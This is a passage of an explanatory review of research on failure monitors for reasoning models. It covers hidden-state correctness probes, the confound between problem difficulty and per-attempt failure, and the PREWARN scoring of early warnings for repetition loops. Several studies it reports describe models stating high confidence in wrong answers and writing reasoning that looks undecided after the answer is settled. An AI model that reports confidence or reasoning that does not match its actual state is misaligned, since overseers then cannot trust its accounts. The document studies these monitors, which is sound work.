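Part of the difference comes simply from comparing two different models. Sourav and Balwani also compared wrong and correct traces that the same model wrote for the same problems. In all three models they compared this way, the wrong traces had slightly fewer sentences on average, but they contained less checking and repetition, the opposite of the collapse pattern. In Llama3-8B, checking took up 60% of sentences in wrong traces and 63% in correct ones. Many of these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The clearest difference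 in all three models was that wrong traces contained more backtracking, but backtracking was rare, at 3.9% of sentences in Llama3-8B's wrong traces and 2.1% in its correct ones.

For the warning test, they set each model's threshold using correct traces from half of the problems, then applied it to the other half.

| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median lead over the answer |
|---|---|---|
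| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | 0 sentences |

The lead time is measured from the alarm to the first sentence that states the final answer. Like Huang and colleagues' lead time for agents, it doesn't show whether the alarm came before anything went wrong.

A larger problem is that Sourav and Balwani, as they acknowledge, don't report how many correct traces raised an alarm. This matters because, for Llama3-8B and OLMo2-13B, the score's AUROC rose above chance only near the end of the trace. Yet if Llama3-8B's wrong traces have about 40 sentences and start announcing the answer around sentence 31, a lead of 23 sentences puts the typical alarm near sentence 8. The score apparently couldn't distinguish wrong traces from correct ones that early, so many of the alarms may have had little to do with the coming failure.

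The result for Llama3-70B at least shows that the method doesn't transfer automatically to a larger model. Sourav and Balwani also call for comparisons with simpler signals such as length, which would show whether the sequence of roles adds anything.

### Failures with no single start

On unsatisfiable problems, the Llama and OLMo models often claimed to have found an assignment that works. To reach the right verdict, a model has to rule out every assignment, for example by splitting the problem into cases and finding a contradiction in each. For the most part, the models that failed proposed assignments and checked them, as they would for a satisfiable problem.

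Sourav and Balwani argue that such failures can spread across the whole trace instead of starting at one faulty step. The model keeps proposing assignments and checking clauses, which are not mistakes in themselves, but it never starts searching for contradictions. That omission has no position in the text. Prompting Llama3-70B to search for contradictions corrected most of its false claims, which supports the idea that the choice of procedure mattered.

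The trace as a whole did reflect the wrong procedure. With features related to the answer removed, the score separated false claims from correct verdicts with an AUROC of 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo2-13B. But the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when Sourav and Balwani used only the sentences before the answer. The pattern therefore helps explain these failures afterwards but gives almost no warning of them.

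The traces can still contain a first invalid step. No assignment satisfies an unsatisfiable problem, so a model that claims to have found one must have wrongly judged at least one clause satisfied or failed to check it. A strict grader could identify the sentence where the model misjudged a clause. If the model skipped the clause, the first false sentence may be the conclusion. Sourav and Balwani did not label individual steps, so their study doesn't show how often each happened. In either case, the first false sentence could come long after the model had settled on a procedure that could not prove the right answer.

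Rollouts could place the start of these failures at a different point. Sampling continuations after each sentence would show whether the model still sometimes switched to searching for contradictions, and when it stopped. For some problems, the chance of switching may have been close to zero from the beginning. Llama3-70B gave the right verdict on only 16% of the unsatisfiable problems at its chosen difficulty levels, so many of its failures may have been likely before it started writing.

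## Do hidden states reveal a failure before the text does?

If a wrong answer is already likely before a model starts writing, as may have been true of many of Llama3-70B's false claims, the model's hidden states might contain a sign of this from the start. Researchers look for such signs with correctness probes, which predict whether the final answer will be right. Some probes score well after one step of reasoning, or even after four tokens. But a high score that early can have other causes, mainly the difficulty of the question, and it doesn't show where a failure starts.

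### What a correctness probe learns

Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on the hidden state at the last token of each trace, with a label $y$ of 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

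Here $N$ is the number of traces and $p_i$ is the probe's score for trace $i$. The first part grows when the probe is confidently wrong. For a trace that failed, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. The second part keeps the weights small, and the constant $C$ controls how strongly. Without the second part, a probe with thousands of weights could fit 100 training traces perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

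Subhnil and colleagues trained a similar probe by attaching the final outcome to every step. They prove that the ideal result of such training is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid h_{1:t})$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and $h_{1:t}$ stands for the hidden states up to step $t$. This is the average continuation value of all prefixes that produce those hidden states. In the triangle example, an ideal probe would put the chance of a correct answer at 0.69 after step 3 and 0.06 after step 4, so the drop would mark the unrecoverable step. On a problem that the model solves once in ten attempts, the same probe would give 0.1 before the model had written anything. That prediction would usually be right, but it contains no drop and therefore no onset.

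### A signal after one step

On Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.787 from the first step alone, while a classifier based on word frequencies in the same step reached 0.59. The researchers also asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of wrong traces, the rating was at least 4 and the probe score was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the wrong answers.

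They trained probes on nine models, this time reading the last token of the finished trace:

| Model | Answers correct | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | Not reported |
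| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

Cross-validation splits the 100 training problems into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The researchers also used the cross-validation scores to choose the best layer, which biases them somewhat upward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on new problems. There is no test on new problems for the two largest models.

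The 72B result is also odd because that model solved only half as many problems as the 14B model, possibly because many of its traces hit the token limit before reaching an answer. If so, a probe that reads the last token could score well just by recognising unfinished traces. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many traces were unfinished.

They also state that the first step captures 98% of the full trace's performance, based on scores of 0.787 for the first step and 0.800 for the full trace in a sample of 89 traces. The same model's full-trace score on 200 problems was 0.953, so the gap between the first step and a finished trace may be much larger. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the first step scored 0.686.

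### Did the signal come before the error?

Yuan and colleagues write that the signal is present before any error appears in the text, but they didn't label where the errors were, so some of the first steps may already have contained one. In their example, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question asks for a week's total. The model correctly gets 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7, a mistake that readers can see in the text. The probe score of 0.932 is for the complete trace, including the mistake, so it doesn't show whether the signal came before the error.

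The comparison with the text is weak for the same reason. A word-frequency classifier uses only which words appear and how often, so it can't check whether 30 is the right number of days. Its AUROC of 0.59 shows that word counts in the first step contain little information about the outcome, but a method that can check such details might find more in the same text.

The gap between the probe scores of wrong and right traces was largest at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.41, but grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace in Qwen2.5-7B. Yuan and colleagues argue that neither pattern fits a probe that only measures text quality. But a probe that detects hard problems would produce the 3B model's pattern, and one that detects errors as the model writes them would produce the 7B model's.

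The probes don't seem to detect errors in general, either. Probes trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of commonsense questions, which is close to chance.

### Hard problems and failing attempts

A monitor has to decide whether the attempt in progress is going wrong, but most tests of correctness probes compare attempts at different problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how an AUROC from such a test splits into two parts:

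$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda \, A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{between}}$$

$\lambda$ is the share of all pairs of one failing and one sound attempt in which both attempts are at the same problem. $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC for these same-problem pairs, and $A_{\text{between}}$ is the AUROC for the other pairs. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its $A_{\text{within}}$ is exactly 0.5.

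An example from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* shows how misleading the overall AUROC can be. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones makes 100 pairs. The failed run has the higher score in 81 pairs and the lower score in one, and the other 18 are ties because both runs belong to the same task. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, even though the predictor's scores depend only on the task and not on what happened in the run.

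If a study uses only one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC never compares two attempts at the same problem. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used this design to test Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After four reasoning tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. Token entropy and length together reached at most 0.59 at eight tokens.

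Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At these rates, predicting success from the group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The AUROC of David's probe fell to 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, and difficulty still varies within each group.

Generation also stopped at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 traces unfinished. Most of those were wrong, presumably in many cases because the model had not reached an answer. The probe may therefore have partly predicted whether the model would finish within the limit, which is a different failure from a mistake in the reasoning.

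Bulut rebuilt an early probe whose description matches David's and ran it on public traces from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which include several attempts at each problem. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten prefix lengths tested. On 192,000 traces, a score based only on each problem's difficulty reached an AUROC of 0.873.

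The first four tokens of an attempt give a probe very little to compare. If two attempts at the same problem both open with "Okay, so I", the model computes the same hidden states for those tokens in both, and no probe can distinguish the attempts from those states.

Bulut also ran a test with a fixed plan on Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used only facts known before the model starts, such as the problem's difficulty level and topic and which model would answer it. Its AUROC was 0.83. Adding entropy, hidden-state measures and other signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test found no clear benefit but doesn't rule out a useful one.

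Agents show the same pattern. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a score based only on task difficulty predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.945 across tasks. Among runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Hidden-state probes were also weak early in a run.

Yuan and colleagues did check for this problem. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe scores of right and wrong traces for the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both kinds. They express the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

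| Model | Problems with right and wrong traces | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, and a $d$ of 0.13 to about 0.54. In the last row, right traces scored as more error-prone than wrong ones, though with 14 problems this could easily be chance. The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match its table. The results suggest that, for some of the models, difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But the comparison apparently used finished traces, so it doesn't test whether the first-step signal remains under the same control.

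### Two answers to one question

The best evidence for an early signal about a particular attempt comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times (four loops). The questions are logic puzzles in which the model must decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

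In an earlier version of the experiment, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking a conclusion that was already in the text. In the new experiment, the probe read only the first 48 tokens, and Kirin left out answers that had stated a conclusion by then. This filter doesn't remove reasoning errors, so the 48 tokens may still contain a misread rule or a faulty deduction.

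On the first set of questions, the hidden-state probe predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions to test whether difficulty explained the gap. On these, most of the hidden states' apparent advantage across questions disappeared. The new baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, including its length, the number of deductions needed and which option was correct. It reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

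Some of the probe's predictive power remained when comparing answers to the same question. Kirin used 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline.

Timing may explain much of the probe's success. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the conclusion came sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, so it may have detected signs that the model was about to answer hastily. A monitor could use such signs, though they wouldn't show that any step was already faulty.

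The result also hasn't carried over to other settings so far. The probe scored the right answer higher in 57% of pairs on another version of the same model and in 53% on school mathematics problems, and both intervals include 50%.

### An answer that can be decoded before it appears

Some probes predict which answer a model will give rather than whether it will be correct. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), using questions with four options. A linear probe on a single token performed near chance, so they used a probe that combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one.

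They compared this probe with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read the reasoning up to the same point and output either the answer the model had reached or "N/A" if the text wasn't sufficient to tell. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, the accuracy of both began near chance and improved gradually.

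Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the two accuracies rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the final answer was also easier to decode early from larger models than from smaller ones.

This is good evidence that a model can be close to its final answer while its written reasoning still seems undecided, but it isn't evidence of an early error signal. If the probe shows at the first paragraph that the model will choose B, a monitor still has to find out whether B is wrong. Gemini's instructions also discouraged it from solving the question itself, which partly explains why it was late.

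### Can a probe find the step where the failure begins?

Subhnil and colleagues tested both prediction and location on 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. At the end of a trace, their correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. For comparison, they trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and sentence length. It reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

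The probe's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but it is smaller than the 0.05 the researchers set in advance as the minimum meaningful gain. When they adjusted the probe's score for trace length, difficulty and three other factors, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

The probe was also worst at detecting failures that became unrecoverable partway through, for which a location matters most. With a threshold of 0.5, it gave a passing score to 81% of these failed 8B traces, compared with 47% of the failed traces that stayed recoverable throughout. Another probe, trained partly on the share of successful rollouts, ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order from the same hidden states. The probes differed in several other ways, so their training labels may not be the only cause. Still, a probe's score evidently depends on its training as well as on the hidden states.

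To locate the unrecoverable step, from which continuations almost never reach a correct answer, the researchers compared their probes with a rule that uses only the length of the trace:

$$\hat{t} = \text{round}\big(f \times (L-1)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of steps and $f$ is a single fraction fitted on other traces. With $f = 0.75$, for instance, the rule gives step 15 in every trace of 21 steps. A guess counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the labelled position. Because unrecoverable steps tend to come late, this crude rule was correct in 46.9% of 2,289 traces from the 4B model.

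A probe trained specifically to locate the unrecoverable step averaged 46.3%. It did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs, even though it read the finished trace, including text that a live monitor would not have. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on rollout success rates, which scored at most 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

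The correctness probe's score barely changes at the unrecoverable step. In the 8B model, its estimated chance of a correct answer was 0.035 lower there than at other steps. Most of that gap comes from the step's late position in the trace. Compared with steps at a similar position, the score was only 0.005 lower. The 4B model showed no detectable difference in the same comparison.

Two problems may have masked a better result. The rollout-based labels are noisy, and nobody knows how high a perfect probe could score against them. The hidden states were also misaligned because of how the researchers stored token positions, so each reading came from up to 512 tokens before the end of the step it was meant to represent. For the final step, about half of the readings came from an earlier step.

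Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more, since the averaged probes did extract some information beyond length. But they didn't repeat the tests with corrected positions. The misalignment could affect the probes but not the length rule, so the comparison may be unfair to the probes.

Training a probe on the share of rollouts that succeed gives it more detailed labels than a single right or wrong, but so far this hasn't solved the problem. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained probes this way on Qwen3 models, which they had write a question about their own partial solution. Probes given the hidden states from both before and after the question predicted success better than probes given either alone. Their average squared error ranged from 0.157 for the 1.7B model to 0.121 for the 14B model. Always guessing 0.5 on right-or-wrong outcomes would give 0.25,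 but the models solved most of the problems, so a constant high guess could also have done well. In Subhnil and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on rollout success rates estimated the value at individual steps less accurately than a rule that always guessed zero.

Finding the first local error may be easier than finding the unrecoverable step. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026), cited by Subhnil and colleagues, identifies the first local error from the geometry of the hidden states. This is compatible with the failure to find the unrecoverable step, because the text up to a local error is enough to identify it, while the unrecoverable step depends on how the model would continue. If the method needs the hidden states of the step that contains the error, it doesn't give an early warning.

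### Earlier than which reader?

A model computes its hidden states from the text so far. Anyone with the weights can run the same prefix through the model again and get the same hidden states, apart from rounding. If $s_t$ is the prefix, $F$ is the model's computation and $g$ is the probe, the probe's score is

$$g(h_{1:t}) = g\big(F(s_t)\big)$$

A model computes its hidden states from the prefix, so a probe on those states is a rule that maps text to a score. The hidden states therefore contain no evidence about the trace beyond what the prefix and the model determine, and no probe can do better than the best possible reader of the prefix. When researchers find a signal "before it appears in the text", they have shown that the probe detects it before a particular reader does.

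The choice of reader can create or remove the lead:

| What the score must identify | Reader of the text | Reader's AUROC | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer, from the first step (Yuan and colleagues) | Word-frequency classifier | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| A correct answer, from 48 tokens (Kirin, first set) | Word-frequency classifier | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The same | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.76 |
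| The same | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| The correct one of two answers to a question (Kirin, second set) | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| A correct answer, from a finished 8B trace (Subhnil and colleagues) | Classifier on eleven text features | 0.77 | 0.81 |

In the first set of logic questions, the probe clearly outperformed two readers but only tied with DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained to judge the same 48 tokens. The tie may depend on the labels, because when Kirin labelled each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.52 while the probe stayed at 0.78. The second set used the stricter labels from the start, and DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe within questions. A word-frequency classifier also did about as well, picking the right answer in 75% of the held-out pairs.

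Boppana and colleagues also tested how early the model itself could answer from its partial reasoning. They cut off the reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. On the recall questions, these forced answers matched the model's eventual answer almost as early as the probe's predictions did, while Gemini's predictions matched it much later. The partial text was therefore enough for a reader with the model's own weights to identify the answer.

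If a model has written "The bridge opened in", a reader who knows nothing about the model can't tell from those words whether it has learned a reliable date. The hidden states may differ between a model that has and one that hasn't, because they depend on the weights as well as the words. If they do differ, a probe can detect the risk of a wrong date before any such reader can.

A probe can also be worth using when reading the text would work just as well. The model has already computed the hidden states, and a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications each time it runs. Fine-tuning a second language model and running it on every response takes far more compute.

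## Can a monitor warn before a repetition loop begins?

Tests of early warning for reasoning errors are hard to interpret because nobody can be sure where the error began. Repetition loops make a better test because a reader can find where the repeated passage first appeared. De Negri and colleagues compared these onsets with the points at which hidden-state probes raised alarms. On two of three models, most alarms came before the loop began, though the probes may have been responding partly to the length of the response.

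### Why models get stuck

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often open-weight reasoning models looped when answering competition mathematics problems. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. When the software always picked the most likely token, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. Raising the temperature, which makes the software pick less likely tokens more often, reduced looping. Most models also looped more on harder problems. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

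OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on reasoning traces from a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues argue that the smaller model learned some of the larger model's probabilities incorrectly.

They propose two ways this can cause a loop. In the first, moving forward is hard to learn and going back is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and returns to an earlier point with probability $p$. If the student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is correct, the best it can do in training is to divide the probability among them:

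$$P(\text{each forward step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}, \qquad P(\text{going back}) = p$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each forward step has probability 0.14 and going back has probability 0.3. A student that always picks the most likely option therefore goes back every time, even though the teacher usually moved forward. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in small models they trained to find paths through graphs. The models often went back and forth between the starting point and the first fork.

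The second cause is a slight preference that persists, so that a model may favour the same option each time it returns to a decision. For example, on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

Once a loop has begun, each repetition makes the next one more likely. Pipis and colleagues found that token probabilities look fairly normal at the start of a loop, and that the model's confidence grows as it repeats itself. In the graph experiment, they produced this effect by making just one training example in 1,000 a loop.

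*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for repetition loops based on attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, most of the attention goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so when the recent text is repetitive, the model predicts the next token largely from the repetitions. Duan and colleagues observed this pattern but didn't alter the attention to test whether it keeps the loop going.

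### A clearer starting point

An annotator can label a loop from the repeated text alone, without deciding whether a statement is true, whether the model later corrected it or whether a correct answer was still reachable. If a model writes "That fails. Let me check the sum again. Let me check the sum again." and keeps repeating the last sentence until it reaches the output limit, the onset is the first "Let", although that sentence looks harmless until the model repeats it.

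People have less room to disagree about where a repetition loop begins than about where a reasoning error begins, since annotators of reasoning errors often chose different steps. For Llama and Mistral, 97% of the loop onsets that a language model proposed were within 64 tokens of the human reviewer's choice. But the reviewers saw the proposals first, and only one person read each response, so the 97% figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

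The proposals for Apertus were less reliable. Of 139 proposed onsets, 13 differed from the reviewer's by at least 256 tokens, and ten of those were 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. A late label can make an alarm in the middle of a loop look like an early warning. The results below use the reviewers' labels.

Some cases remain debatable. A model that writes "N = 41" and then "N = 42" may be working through a list, and most of the labels that reviewers overturned were of this kind. A model can also keep returning to the same ideas without repeating its words. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their hidden states and found traces in which the model kept returning to the same few groups before it repeated any sentence exactly. If this counts as the failure, the onset is earlier, and some apparent warnings would come after it.

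### How to score the alarms

De Negri and colleagues call their test protocol PREWARN, and it has three steps. The first is to choose a false-alarm budget, $\beta$, which is the largest acceptable share of sound responses that raise an alarm. The threshold $\tau$ is then the lowest one that stays within the budget on a validation set, a group of responses kept out of the probe's training:

$$\tau^* = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{\text{sound responses with an alarm at } \tau}{\text{all sound responses}} \le \beta\right\}$$

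With 1,000 sound validation responses and a budget of 5%, at most 50 may contain a token that scores at or above the threshold.

The second step is to run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold. The third is to compare its alarms with the onsets, using five measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of looping responses that raise an alarm at any point |
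| Early-warning rate | Among looping responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset |
| Lead | Median distance from the first alarm to the onset, over all looping responses with an alarm |
| Warning coverage | Share of the 256 tokens before the onset that score at or above the threshold |
| Earlier coverage | The same share for all text before those 256 tokens |

Suppose four responses each start looping at token 1,000. The monitor raises its first alarm at token 700 in one response, 900 in the second and 1,050 in the third, and raises none in the fourth. It detects three of the four loops, so the detection rate is 75%. Two of the three alarms come before the loop begins, so the early-warning rate is 67%. The leads are 300, 100 and −50 tokens, with a median of 100.

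The early-warning rate counts only the loops that the monitor caught, so it means little without the detection rate. A monitor that caught one loop in a hundred, but caught it early, would score 100%. Similarly, a monitor that flags a fifth of tokens throughout a text has a warning coverage of 20% without responding to the approach of a loop. Warning coverage suggests that a probe has picked up a sign of the coming loop only if the coverage rises towards the onset.

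### What chance alone achieves

Random alarms will sometimes precede a loop by chance, so De Negri and colleagues use them as a baseline for every monitor. The random alarms flag each token with the same small probability, set so that they use up the same false-alarm budget as the monitor.

A random alarm is about equally likely to fall anywhere in a response. In a response of 4,096 tokens, it comes before the onset about 24% of the time if the loop starts at token 1,000, and about 73% of the time if the loop starts at token 3,000. The early-warning rate of random alarms therefore depends on where a model's loops tend to start. At a 5% budget, this rate was 25% for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

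Random alarms also have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because looping responses are long. If a looping response has 4,096 tokens, a sound one has 500, and every token gets a random score, the highest score falls in the looping response with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89.

A rule that uses only length does even better, with an AUROC of 0.999 or higher on all three models. It raises an alarm when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit. By then the loop has filled the rest of the response, so the rule never gives advance warning.

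De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of real probes without changing their AUROC. When they shuffled the scores within each Apertus response, 95% to 96% of first alarms came before the onset, compared with 1% to 2% when they kept only the highest score in each response.

### Results on three models

The experiment used 3,630 prompts covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and medical questions. Each of the three models (7 to 8 billion parameters) answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The loops arose in ordinary sampling, without prompts designed to provoke them.

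The researchers trained linear probes to give a high score starting 256 tokens before onset. They tried nearly every layer and chose the layer with the highest warning coverage on the validation set. The table shows the results at a 5% budget, on new prompts from the same sources as the training data.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping responses | 116 (3.2%) | 284 (7.8%) | 315 (8.6%) |
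| Detection rate | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Early-warning rate | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Early-warning rate of random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before onset | 137 tokens before onset | 108 tokens after onset |
| Warning coverage | 18.6% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Earlier coverage | 6.3% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| False alarms on sound responses | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes flagged about three times as many tokens in the last 256 tokens before a loop began as in earlier text. On Mistral, the probe flagged slightly fewer just before the loop than in earlier text. The Mistral probe is useful for detecting loops, but it shows no sign of responding before they begin.

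An alarm that comes after the onset can still come before a reader would notice anything. If the repeated passage is 150 tokens long, an alarm 108 tokens after the onset comes during the first pass, before any repetition. A rule that counts repeated phrases can't raise an alarm until at least part of a second pass has appeared. On Mistral, the rule's median first alarm came 156 tokens after the onset, about 50 tokens later than the probe's.

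Counting every loop also changes the comparison with random alarms. Random alarms caught only 35% of Mistral's loops, so they came before the onset in about 6% of all its loops. The probe's alarms came before the onset in 26% of all loops, with a similar number of false alarms.

### In 1,000 responses

Loops are rare, so false alarms can outnumber warnings even when the false-alarm rate is low. At Apertus's rate, about 32 of 1,000 responses would loop and 968 would be sound. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the probe would flag all 32 loops, about 21 of them before the onset. It would also falsely flag about 54 of the sound responses (5.6%).

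Of the 75 alarms with no loop under way, then, only 21 would lead to one. An operator who stopped the response at each of them would interrupt more than two sound responses for every loop avoided. The balance changes with the budget:

| False-alarm budget | Loops flagged | Flagged before the onset | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 13 | 14 |
| 5% | 32 | 21 | 54 |
| 10% | 32 | 24 | 104 |

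Raising the budget from 1% to 5% adds eight early warnings and 40 false alarms. Raising it further to 10% adds three more early warnings and 50 more false alarms. Some of these false alarms may be justified, because the test counts a response as sound if it loops for a while and then ends normally.

The strict 1% budget works much less well on the other two models. The early-warning rate was 18% for Llama and 8% for Mistral, lower than the 32% and 15% for random alarms. The probes still caught 97% and 89% of the loops, but usually after the loops had started.

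### Simpler rules and more elaborate probes

De Negri and colleagues tested two kinds of rule that need no training, one based on repetition in the recent text and the other on the model's confidence. At the 5% budget, the best of them had an early-warning rate of 30% on Apertus, 36% on Llama and 20% on Mistral, only slightly above the rate for random alarms.

The confidence rules warned less often than random alarms on all three models. This fits the finding that probabilities still look normal when a loop begins. Duan and colleagues report that entropy drops sharply where the text starts to repeat, which is after the onset as De Negri and colleagues define it.

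The repetition rules did better on Llama with a 10% budget. The best rule raised its first alarm before 53% of the loops began, compared with 37% for random alarms and 72% for the probe. That rule measured repetition over thousands of tokens, so it may have picked out responses that were repetitive from the start.

The researchers also trained adapted probes, which add small adjustments to the model's layers to make a warning signal easier to read. The original model still writes the response, so an adapted probe, unlike an ordinary one, requires a second pass through the adjusted layers.

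Adaptation greatly increased the number of flagged tokens but barely changed how often the first alarm was early:

| Adapted probe, same layer as the ordinary one | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning rate | 70% | 66% | 31% |
| Median first alarm | 214 tokens before onset | 236 tokens before onset | 76 tokens after onset |
| Warning coverage | 52% | 49% | 15% |
| Earlier coverage | 35% | 24% | 14% |

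Many of the extra flags fell far from the loop. On Apertus, the adapted probe flagged 35% of the text before the last 256 tokens, up from 6%. Most of these flags came in responses that already had an early alarm, so they added no new warnings. A probe that flags so much of a response may be detecting that the response as a whole is likely to fail, rather than a change shortly before the loop.

### Is the probe reading the length?

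Most sound responses in this experiment are short, so a long response is more likely to loop. On Apertus and Llama, the typical loop starts later than the point where a typical sound response ends. A probe could therefore score well by estimating how many tokens the model has written, without detecting any sign of repetition.

Loops began at a median of roughly token 820 on Apertus, 1,140 on Llama and 410 on Mistral, as estimated from the published alarm delays. The length rule always fires at token 4,096, and on Apertus its alarm came a median of 3,276 tokens after the onset, which puts the median onset around token 820. Sound responses averaged very roughly 600 tokens on Apertus and Llama and 500 on Mistral, judging by the false-alarm figures for random alarms.

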